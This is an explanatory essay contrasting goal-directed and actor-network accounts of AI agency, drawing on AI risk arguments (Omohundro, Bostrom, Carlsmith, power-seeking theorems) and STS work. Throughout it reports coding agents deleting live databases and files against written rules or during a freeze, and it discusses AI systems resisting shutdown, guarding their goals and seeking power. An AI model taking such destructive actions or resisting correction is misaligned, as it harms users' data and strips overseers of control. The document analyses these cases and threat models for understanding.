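# Goal-directed and distributed accounts of agency in reasoning about AI risk

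## What is the disagreement about?

Agency is the capacity to act, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what has it. Many arguments about AI risk treat a single AI system as an agent with its own goals, and predict its behaviour from what would serve those goals. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how people make and use science and technology, instead attribute action to networks of people, organisations, infrastructure and artifacts. They regard "the agent" as a label that an observer puts on one part of such a network. The two accounts lead to different forecasts about advanced AI and different advice on controlling it, and the difference is already visible in quite small accidents.

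### One accident, described twice

In a hypothetical case, a firm sells booking software to dental clinics. An engineer asks the firm's coding agent, an AI program that can write code and run commands, to fix a bug that makes some appointments appear twice. The agent traces the duplicates to a batch of old records. It then finds a password in a settings file, deletes the database that holds every clinic's live bookings, and begins to rebuild it from scratch.

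A natural explanation for the deletion is that the agent was trying to remove the duplicates and mistook the database for a test copy. Wiping a test copy and starting again is a quick, sensible way to clear out bad records. On this account, the deletion follows from an aim and a mistaken belief, as it would if a new employee had done it.

A second explanation focuses on the circumstances and hardly mentions the aim. The password gave access to everything because whoever created it two years earlier had picked the first option on the hosting company's form. The release was due on Friday. The vendor of the coding tool had set it to run commands without asking for confirmation. The colleague who used to review such changes had left in the spring, and the firm had not replaced her. The developer of the underlying AI model had trained it on tasks that rewarded it for finishing but mostly not for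 stopping to ask. If one or two of these facts had been different, the clinics would probably have kept their bookings.

Both explanations fit what happened on Thursday, but they lead to different predictions and remedies. Someone who relies on the first expects the agent to keep behaving this way. If its password gives it less access, it will look for another way past whatever blocks the task, and it will take similar shortcuts at other firms. The remedy is therefore to retrain or replace the model. Someone who relies on the second expects that, at the same firm, a rival's model or a tired engineer with a script will sooner or later delete something too. The firm should therefore limit what the password gives access to, change the default and hire a reviewer.

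The firm could test this by rebuilding the setting on dummy data and running the same job a few hundred times, varying the model and how much access the password gives, then counting the deletions. The count would very likely depend on both, and the test could show how they interact. Broad access might be harmless with one model and disastrous with another.

A real accident closely resembled the invented one. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it had a problem with login credentials. Abdelwahab gave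 the view from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and used both explanations. He wrote that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something unrelated. He also wrote that it had found a token (a stored access key) that gave access to the customer's whole account, and that Railway's programming interface carried out deletions immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. This fix is weak evidence for the second explanation, since Railway could change its own interface but could not retrain Claude.

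The agent's own account deserves even more caution. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent as telling the engineers who confronted it that it had guessed instead of checking and had decided on its own to make the deletion to fix the credentials problem. This apparent confession of motive may be a plausible reconstruction, written without special access to what led to the command. A language model produces such a passage the same way it produces any other text, in response to the question it was given.

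OpenAI has repaired its coding agent Codex at both levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a sandbox, a closed-off workspace that by default blocks network access and confines file edits to the current project. It also describes a change to the model's training. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so it trained the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The tendency to attempt destructive actions was in the model, which fits the first explanation, but it is so narrow that it looks more like a habit than a goal.

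Neither level alone explains a later fault. In July 2026 users reported that GPT-5.6 was deleting their files, and Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions whole production databases among the losses. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions usually happened when the user had granted full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. In these cases, he said, the model tried to redefine the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, then deleted the home folder by mistake. A sandbox would have limited the damage, but the lack of one does not explain why the model tampered with that setting.

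### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. A computer uses the weights to calculate which fragments of text are likely to follow a given text. A model on its own cannot delete anything. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that gives it standing instructions and a task. When the model's output contains a command in an agreed format, the program runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the output indicates that the task is finished.

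The commands that the program accepts are the agent's tools. Permissions determine what the tools can reach, such as which files and databases. People also stay involved. In the scheme described in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a human sets the task, clarifies it where necessary and authorises the actions that need approval.

An instruction and a permission can look alike to the person who sets them up, but they work very differently. An instruction is text that the model processes, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. A permission is enforced outside the model and limits which actions it can carry out. The PocketOS agent had a written rule against destructive commands, but the rule could not block them. In July 2025, the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared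 "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). Whatever the freeze consisted of, it did not remove the agent's access to the database.

The word "agent" can refer here to a model (the trained weights), an instance (one running copy of the weights), or a deployed system (that copy together with its instructions, tools, permissions and users). *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for identifying AI agents, makes similar distinctions among a model, which stays the same until someone retrains it, a configuration, which lasts for a session or a task, and the copies of a configuration, thousands of which may run at once.

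At the dental software firm, "the agent is dangerous" could refer to the model, the deployed system or the instance. If it refers to the model, it could be a warning to every customer of the model's developer, because a great many other companies rent the same one. If it refers to the deployed system, which includes the password in the settings file and the engineer who typed the request, it could describe one badly arranged office. If it refers to the instance, which existed for part of Thursday, it may describe little more than bad luck, because a language model's output usually involves some chance and another run might have produced a harmless command.

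Even counting agents is difficult. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether seventeen running copies of Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but these are hard to isolate in practice, partly because a developer can copy an agent with or without its instructions and its conversation so far.

### What "goal" and "agency" usually mean

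Philosophers and engineers use "agency" for different things, as *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out. In philosophy it usually refers to intentional action, and to what an agent's mental states contribute to causing it. In engineering the bar is much lower. Miehling and colleagues attribute "functional agency" to a system that meets three conditions:

- it generates actions towards some objective, using information from its environment;
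- it represents how actions relate to outcomes;
- it adapts its behaviour when that relation changes, so as to keep up its performance.

A thermostat fails the test because it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt. The coding agent passes fairly easily. It reads error messages and chooses commands, it has some representation of what a deletion will do, though a bad one in this case, and it would have tried another approach if the command had failed. None of this requires consciousness or a goal that the system chose.

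Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree rather than setting a threshold for it. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system can have more of one and less of another, so a robot vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva both count as agents, with modest levels of these capacities. They observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, while the systems form the sub-goals and plans. At the dental firm, fixing the bug was the engineer's goal, and wiping the database was a step that emerged during the run.

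People can therefore misunderstand one another when they discuss "the agent's goal", which can mean the job that the engineer typed in, the sub-goal of wiping the database, or a lasting aim that training has left in the weights and that shows up in job after job. Arguments about AI risk usually depend on a lasting aim, because they go on to claim that resources and continued operation would help with almost any such aim (instrumental convergence). A deleted database is evidence of a sub-goal at most. Official definitions do not clear up the ambiguity. In the standards vocabulary that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, an AI agent acts "to achieve its goals", while an AI system produces outputs for "human-defined objectives".

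### The two pictures

On the agent picture, an AI system's behaviour is best explained and predicted by its own goals. The view is attractive because it would let an observer predict behaviour from little information. If a model really has a stable aim, an observer who knows that aim can predict what the model will do in unfamiliar offices without knowing their passwords and staffing. People who hold this view need not think the model is conscious, and they can accept that permissions matter, since permissions give a capable agent opportunities to use. They must hold, however, that something in the weights stays the same when the surroundings change. The training that made the dental firm's agent so keen to finish fits this view as well as the other one, because on the agent picture goals come from training.

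The network picture holds that a network of people, organisations, infrastructure and artifacts produces the behaviour, and that the behaviour is best explained at that level. STS has long opposed technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society by itself. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) describes the field as studying how technical artifacts and social practices shape one another. One school in STS, actor-network theory, counts anything that affects what others do as an actor, which would include the hosting company's form. On the network picture, the model can still play an active part, but no one can work out the behaviour from the model alone. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on related work in organisation research, argues that AI agents are not passive artifacts. For example, one agent's criticism of a draft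 can become the criterion by which a firm decides, and several agents may coordinate before any person sees the result.

### Three questions that run together

One question is what agency is. This question is conceptual, and much of the answer depends on the definition one adopts. The coding agent has functional agency, and whether it acts intentionally in the philosopher's sense is open to dispute. Supporters of either picture can accept both statements. Chai and Railton add that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, so someone might even accept the agent picture's notion of agency and apply it to the whole firm.

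Another question is which description predicts behaviour better. This is an empirical question that swapping models and setups would help to answer, and the answer could differ between kinds of behaviour. It also need not match the answer to the conceptual question. Someone who thinks that talk of a program's "aims" is a figure of speech may still find it the best available way to predict the program's next command.

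Who should answer for the result is a further question, for law and ethics. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the technical definition of an AI agent does not require it to be a legal person. It cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who describe two ways to arrange accountability: tie every agent to a legally responsible human, or make the agent itself a legal person with assets to pay damages. A court could hold the human responsible even if it fully accepted the goal-directed account.

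A dispute over an outage at Amazon shows how easily these questions get mixed together. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. They said that engineers had let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) that could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or by hand, and it began requiring peer review for access to live systems. By calling the cause "user error", Amazon also assigned blame. Its explanation rests on a prediction about what would have happened without Kiro, and it gave no evidence for that prediction. The role may well have allowed anyone to delete the environment, but that doesn't mean an engineer working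 by hand would have done so. Amazon has a reason to prefer its explanation because it sells such agents, while the competing account comes from unnamed sources.

People who agree about causes can still disagree about blame. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, temporarily lost years of course data when Anthropic's Claude Code erased his live site. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and removing the safety checks. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, also looked beyond the agent to its surroundings, but he blamed an entire industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe, and he contacted his lawyers.

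People who hold different accounts of agency can agree on one question and differ on another. An AI safety researcher and an STS scholar who visited the dental software firm might both call the program an agent in the functional sense and think the firm owes the clinics compensation. They could still disagree about whether buying a different model would prevent another deletion.

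## Why do AI risk arguments treat a system as having stable goals?

People who argue that advanced AI is dangerous rarely say what lasting goal a system would have. They claim they can predict much of its behaviour without knowing that goal.

### Different goals, same steps

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, was a robot whose only goal is to play chess, with no fear or greed programmed into it. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more games, so a robot that can foresee this has a reason to stop them. Extra computing power would improve its play, which gives it a reason to break into other machines.

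The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five:

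- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, or keeping its final goals unchanged, because an agent with new goals will stop working for the old ones;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions;
- technological perfection, because efficient methods produce more of what the agent values from the same inputs;
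- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom allowed exceptions to these instrumental goals. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence, and one with equally powerful competitors may lose more than it gains by expanding. He also disliked the word "drive", because most people file tax returns to avoid trouble in pursuing their other goals, and no one would say they have a drive to file them.

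Goal-content integrity matters most here because it is meant to explain why goals would be stable. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and lets a malicious arsonist give it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against what it had valued, so it has a reason to guard its goals beforehand. Bostrom allowed that an agent might still change its goals, for example to convince a partner that it will keep a bargain. A more serious limitation is that the argument assumes an agent that already has a final goal and looks far enough ahead to protect it. It can explain why such a goal would last, but not why a system would have one. For example, a system that takes its aims from each new instruction has no goal to protect between tasks.

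A system that has a reason to gain resources does not necessarily have a reason to fight for them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI system that could threaten humanity, but could not be confident of winning, would have less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned these ideas into an argument with a date and probabilities. He considered what he called APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They engage in agentic planning, meaning they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic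 awareness, meaning this model represents fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

Each probability below is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so they can be multiplied down the column.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
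| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
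| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to put much weight on the number. His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%.

The third and fourth premises concern the system's goals. Carlsmith described an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. A fault in the system's objectives causes this harm, but the system is not seeking power in the political sense. It would be if it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply town A, or resisted the engineers who came to correct it. Carlsmith expected faulty objectives to lead to power-seeking by default, though he treated this as an empirical claim that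 could turn out false. Training might produce a system that never considers such plans, but he doubted that this would be easy, because the system would have to understand that power would help it and still consistently ignore this.

Some critics object that many intelligent people show little desire for power. Carlsmith replied that most people will not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Their modest behaviour may only show that power is hard to get. This is a good reply, but it makes the prediction that an AI system will seek power depend on the system's circumstances as well as its goals. If laws, rivals and locked doors keep most people from seeking power, they might also keep an AI system from seeking it, for as long as they remain effective.

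### The argument from coherence

One reason to expect capable systems to have definite goals comes from economics. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent is booking a conference venue. It prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis (the cities are Omohundro's). It holds a booking in Chicago and will pay $50 to move to a city it prefers. A travel agent offers it New York, then Memphis, then Chicago, and the AI pays each time because it prefers the new city to the one it has booked. It ends up with its original booking and $150 less, and the travel agent can repeat the cycle.

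Omohundro connected examples like this to the expected utility theorem. As he summarised it, an agent can be exploited in this way unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility, that is, as if it gave each outcome a score, weighted each score by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. He expected a self-improving AI system to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them before anyone exploited them, unless removing them took too many resources.

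The theorem restricts the pattern of an agent's choices, but it does not determine what the agent values. Perhaps the purchasing agent values changing its bookings, in the way that some people enjoy a round trip. In that case its preferences are consistent, and it spent the $150 on something it values. If scores can apply to whole histories of events, any behaviour, even a robot's random twitching, maximises some score, since one can give the highest score to whatever the system did. An observer who knows only that a system is coherent therefore can't conclude that it would resist being switched off.

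Coherence also doesn't show that a goal lasts. The purchasing agent could have one consistent ranking of cities on Thursday and another on Friday, after a new instruction. A trader who knew about the change could profit from it, but the agent would have a reason to prevent this only if it cared about its combined results over both days. The agent could also protect itself more easily by following a rule against buying back any booking it has given up than by making its preferences consistent. Bostrom made a related point about inconsistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can exploit them with a set of bets, but an agent that never bets, or expects to meet no such bookmaker, has little to lose by keeping them.

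A defender can reply that developers want systems that produce working code, profits and cured patients, not systems that value arbitrary histories. To deliver such results reliably in many settings, a system has to make choices that fit together. This seems right, but the pressure towards goals then comes from what developers reward, and the argument relies much less on the theorem.

### What training selects for

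Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect developers to end up with systems that plan. Planning is useful, especially in complicated and unfamiliar settings that offer little chance for trial and error. Training planners may also be the most efficient way to automate many tasks. Finally, planning may emerge as a by-product of training for something else. He gave the most weight to usefulness, and said he would find it substantially comforting if such systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

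Different goals can produce the results that training rewards. In an example Carlsmith took from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, a developer trains a system to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system could learn to look for the arrow instead of the exit, and it would perform perfectly until someone put the arrow somewhere else. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who care about sex, status and avoiding injury, and who use contraception.

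The maze system might not have a goal even in this modest sense. It could turn towards anything green by reflex, which would earn the same reward in simple mazes. The developer could test for this by blocking the usual path to the arrow. A system that plans would look for a detour, while one with only the reflex would probably get stuck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this difference shrinks as tasks get harder. A strong chess program behaves as if it wanted to win. It defends its pieces, sees threats coming and exploits mistakes, whether or not it feels anything. On their view, these habits are part of playing well, and a developer could not remove them without weakening the program. Training on hard real-world problems would likewise reinforce whatever keeps a system working around obstacles, because systems that give up fail.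 Yudkowsky had put the idea more cautiously in an earlier passage that Carlsmith quotes, writing that goal pursuit may to some extent be "a convergent or default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough".

This argument is convincing evidence that goal-like behaviour doesn't need a special ingredient that developers could leave out, but it is less convincing as an argument for lasting goals. The chess program's apparent desire to win is confined to the board, and the program does nothing to stop its owner from closing the window. Anyone who predicts lasting goals in a general system must also assume that training on long and varied tasks will produce an aim that the system carries from one task to the next. Training might instead produce a general skill at pursuing whatever task comes up. A system with this skill could work very persistently on one task, then stop pursuing its goal when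 it moves to another.

Competence can also come from parts that do not share a goal. Carlsmith imagined automating a chief executive's job with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. None of these systems has the goal of raising the company's earnings within the law, but together they plan towards it. Carlsmith counted the combination as an agentic planner, so on his account there is still a goal, but it belongs to the larger system. But if the goal belongs to the combination, it is not obvious why the combination should include only the software and not the board that set the target.

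Carlsmith also thought people had a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. In 2021 he was unsure whether the language models that wrote code were planning at all. Today's coding agents have weakened that doubt, but they could still plan well without a single goal that connects their many jobs.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes. In this standard model, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which someone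 can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

A simplified case shows where the result comes from. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three exits, each leading to a different permanent state. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these and one of the exits does in the other 18, so an agent that cares only about its long-run reward will enter the room in three-quarters of cases. With 99 exits, it would do so in 99% of cases. The agent usually avoids shutdown only because shutdown is one end state among many, since the model includes no survival instinct.

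The word "most" therefore refers to a count of possible reward functions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the theorems describe tendencies across possible goals and establish nothing about any particular agent. Developers don't choose reward functions at random. They may work hard to find one of the 6 in which the agent shuts down, although the theorem shows that an arbitrary mistake is more likely to produce one of the 18 in which it doesn't.

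The theorems also assume an agent that collects reward perfectly. Alexander Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents. But Turner has also argued, as *The Veto Variable* notes, that trained policies do not optimise reward. Reward determines how the weights change during training, and the resulting system need not pursue it. Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect from one objective to another. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar considered agents that learn one of the many goals compatible with their training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results still assume that the system has an objective.

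Even if an agent would avoid shutdown, it does not follow that it would take power from people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues support this further step with a conjecture but no extended argument. They conjectured that when an agent values future rewards almost as much as present ones, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This may be true, but the simplified case does not show it, because the agent only walks into a room in a building with no one else in it.

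*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review by scholars of technology and society of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevailed. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, social agency or the power of large technology companies. Some defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, and one expected AI systems to develop motivations on becoming aware of their own mortality. The charge of anthropomorphism does not fit the theorems, which depend on counting, or Bostrom, who began his paper with a warning against it. The criticism about missing institutions is much more applicable to the theorems, because their model has an agent and an environment but no company that might retrain the agent or tighten security around it.

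### How long the goals have to last

Carlsmith tried to assume as little as possible about goals. His definition of agentic planning does not require a system to represent its objectives explicitly, maximise expected utility, or have objectives that are long-term or constant across circumstances, so a system that plans only while it has a task can qualify. But he needed stronger assumptions to predict power-seeking, because a system that meets only this weak definition might plan very well and still pose little risk of a takeover. He acknowledged the danger of using a weak notion of planning at one point in the argument and a strong one at another. The prediction holds only if the system's goals persist in three respects.

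The goals in these arguments have to persist over time, because gaining power usually takes effort or resources now and brings benefits later. Carlsmith observed that systems with short-term objectives have weaker reasons to deceive people or stockpile resources, although a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. A system that behaves well through months of testing in order to be deployed must still have the same aim when testing ends.

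AI risk arguments depend on a system's goals persisting across situations. These arguments are used to predict what a system will do when it first has a real opportunity to gain power, and by then its surroundings may look nothing like its training. If its goals change with the setting, as they might when the same model moves from writing news articles to maintaining code, an observer cannot apply a prediction about one setting to the other. Experimenters can measure how much a model's values shift between settings.

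The goals also have to persist across copies, because a single instance that runs for a few hours cannot accumulate much. Bostrom pointed out that software agents can duplicate themselves, so the survival of a particular copy may matter little to them, and a key part of survival is that their goals continue. If each copy gets its goal from its own instructions, a thousand copies could have a thousand different goals, and none would have a reason to continue another's work. But if the goal is in the weights they share, one copy could take up a plan where another left off.

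## What does it mean to say that agency belongs to a network?

The arguments for power-seeking concern what a system that already has a goal would do to the people and machines around it. Scholars who use actor-network theory (ANT), which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s, ask instead what had to be in place before anything could act at all. They answer that agency belongs to a network. This can be read as a modest claim about causes or as a denial that any AI system could have agency of its own.

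### The citizen and the gun

Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, wanted to give objects a part in explanations of human action. His best-known example, which he reworked in the chapter *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, is the American dispute over gun control. Campaigners for stricter laws say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people do. Latour interpreted both positions in ways he admitted were caricatures. He took the campaigners to mean that a gun transforms whoever holds it, so that an angry but decent citizen can become a killer. He took the Association to mean that a gun is a neutral tool, which lets a bad person do faster what he would otherwise have done with a knife.

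Latour's own account follows a "programme of action", the series of goals, steps and intentions in a story about an agent. Suppose an angry man wants to hurt someone but isn't strong enough, so he gets a gun. He may do exactly what he had planned, using the gun only as a tool. Or he may drop his plan and do what guns are made for. Latour thought a third outcome was more common, in which a new goal appears that matches neither the man's programme nor the gun's. The man meant only to injure, but with the gun in his hand he wants to kill. The example is a little weak, since killing is close to what guns are made for. Latour called this shift translation, a word Callon had used for the way one party enlists others in its project. The actor is now a combination of man and gun, which Latour called a citizen-gun. Both have changed, since the man has a new goal and the gun is being pointed instead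 of lying in a drawer.

English speakers rarely call a gun an agent, so Latour used the word "actant" for anything, human or nonhuman, that has a part in an action. Actants can be any size. He suggested replacing the gunman with a class of unemployed loiterers, or with unconscious motives, and the gun with a trigger, a spring and a firing pin. He also allowed that nonhuman actants have goals, which he said engineers would rather call functions. A door closer has a goal in this sense, so a goal of this kind is much less than the lasting aim that AI risk arguments need.

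Latour then extended the idea to action in general. When a chimpanzee sharpens a stick to get a banana, the chimpanzee and the stick reach the banana together. Flying belongs to an association that includes airports, planes and ticket counters, so on his account it is the US Air Force that flies, not the B-52.

One can draw three claims from these examples, each bolder than the one before it:

- the dependence claim: what happens depends on the whole network, so nobody can explain it from one part alone;
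- the relational claim: agency is an effect of the relations among the parts, and no part has it as a property of its own;
- the status claim: agency is a standing that people grant to some things and refuse to others, so even a network has none until someone treats it as an agent.

### What an outcome depends on

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995) provides good evidence for the dependence claim. For the book, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier. Near land, the team fixed the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and telephoned the bearings to a recorder, who logged them. A plotter then drew each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship was roughly where the lines crossed. No one worked out the position alone. Much of the hard mathematics had gone into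 the chart and the plotting tool long before, so the plotter mostly had to line up an edge and draw. Hutchins concluded that the team and its instruments formed a cognitive system whose abilities differed from those of the people in it.

The ship once lost power on its way into harbour, and its gyrocompass failed. To get each true bearing, the team then had to add the ship's magnetic heading, two corrections and the landmark's direction relative to the bow. The recorder and the plotter kept trying different ways to divide the arithmetic, and made many mistakes. After dozens of bearings, they settled into a division of labour that nobody had designed.

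Few people would reject the dependence claim after reading this. But everyone on the bridge also wanted to keep the ship from running aground, and without that aim it would be hard to explain why they kept adding numbers after the compass failed. Latour's stories also depend on an aim. The gunman wants revenge and the chimpanzee wants the banana before either picks anything up. Both find a way round an obstacle, which is what would distinguish a maze-running system with a goal from one that only turns towards green things. A network can therefore contain a part with its own goal, while the outcome still depends on the other parts.

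Removing a link shows how much the dependence matters. If the dental software firm's coding agent would have looked for another way in after getting a weaker password, the deletion depended on the network only in the loose sense that some route had to exist.

### Agency as an effect of relations

Latour (2005) counts something as an actor if it makes a difference to what another agent does and a trial could detect that difference. As Timaite and Castelle note in *Agents without Agency* (2025), he thought that people who reserve action for beings with intentions cannot explain how a hammer, a basket or a list could act. By his test, the hosting company's form, the engineer and the model were all actors in the deletion. The test doesn't rank them or distinguish an actor that intends a result from one that only affects it.

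Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber applied relational thinking to weapons in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016). The chapter opens with a US Department of Defense passage about progress from automatic systems, which need human control, to autonomous systems that decide and react without it. In that passage, autonomy is a capacity that engineers build into a machine. Suchman and Weber rejected this idea and proposed treating agency and autonomy as effects of how people talk about humans and machines, and of the practices that join or separate them. For example, a drone that flies for hours with nobody at the controls looks autonomous to someone who ignores the people who chose its route, maintain its satellite link and interpret its pictures.

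Suchman (2016) still asked what a machine would have to be able to do. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, presented at a meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, takes autonomy to mean self-directed action and examines what awareness of a situation this requires of a human, a machine or a combination of them. Lawful action in war requires the ability to tell combatants from civilians, which a given system either has or lacks.

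The relational claim is right about many abilities. The ability to fix the carrier's position every few minutes belonged to the team, in the sense that no member could have done it alone. But when a whole has a property, its parts can still have related properties. For example, a choir sings in harmony, which no singer can do alone, but each member of the choir is also singing.

A defender could answer that whatever a part seems to bring with it came from earlier relations. Latour wrote that a gun changes its holder more or less, depending on the other associations the person carries. Similarly, a language model's habits come from the people who wrote its training text and from the developer who rewarded some outputs over others. This is true, but a habit acquired from others can remain in the model afterward, just as people who emigrate keep the first language they learned from others. If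 training has left an aim in a model's weights, a second firm that rents the model gets the aim too, without the first firm's staff, forms or deadlines. Experiments can test whether aims carry over like this, and the relational claim gives no reason to expect that they don't.

It is also unclear where a network stops. Latour described an overhead projector that nobody notices during a lecture until it breaks down. Repairers gather, and what had seemed a single thing becomes a lens, a bulb and many other parts, each with its own function. He left the number of actants open. This is realistic about accidents. After the PocketOS deletion, "the agent" likewise became a model, a stored key and an interface with no delay. But anyone who says that agency is a property of the whole has to say which whole. The citizen-gun belongs to a household, and the household to a country with a gun lobby. The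 larger the supposed agent gets, the less it explains about this particular shooting. An investigator can sensibly stop where adding another element no longer changes the answer. The boundary then depends on the question being asked, which is fine in a search for causes but awkward for a claim about what agency really is.

### Agency as a status that people grant

According to Timaite and Castelle, Fabian Anicker and colleagues studied how people distinguish agents from non-agents, rather than what agency really is, in their 2024 article *The Matrix of AI Agency*. They also asked under what conditions people start to treat an AI system as an agent, a process they call the social licensing of agency. People can hold a licensed agent to account for what it does. Only some people are in a position to grant a licence, and they don't grant one to everything. In a related experiment by Anicker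 and a co-author, people talked to ChatGPT and then filled in a questionnaire. Some described the chatbot as having the qualities of an agent, and others did not.

Some languages make such judgements easier to observe. Samoan grammar, for example, can give an anthropologist clues about who or what a speaker thinks caused an event, which English speakers can easily leave vague.

Timaite and Castelle, who work at the University of Warwick, used the idea of licensing to examine how AI researchers have defined agents since the mid-1990s. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most cited papers, and followed citations in both directions to see where definitions came from and who took them up. They then picked a small number of definitions that they considered exemplary and checked them against a grid, which they based on work by the linguistic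 anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. For each definition they recorded whether it places agency in an individual or spreads it over several humans or machines. They also looked for three elements of flexibility:

- control over one's behaviour;
- composition, or designing that behaviour to achieve something;
- anticipation of how others will react.

Finally, they looked for three elements of accountability, namely evaluation (praise or blame from others), entitlement to act and obligation to act.

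Timaite and Castelle's table covers six definitions from 1993 to 1997, including the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known textbook. All six include control and composition, and five place agency entirely in the individual. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of several agents, included anticipation and obligation, such as an expectation that an agent will return a favour. None of the six includes evaluation or entitlement. Timaite and Castelle found the same individualism in more recent papers that describe AI systems as increasingly agentic. They consider such descriptions nonsensical, and cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who denied that agency is a quantity anyone can measure. The same objection would presumably apply to Chai and Railton's list of capacities that come in degrees.

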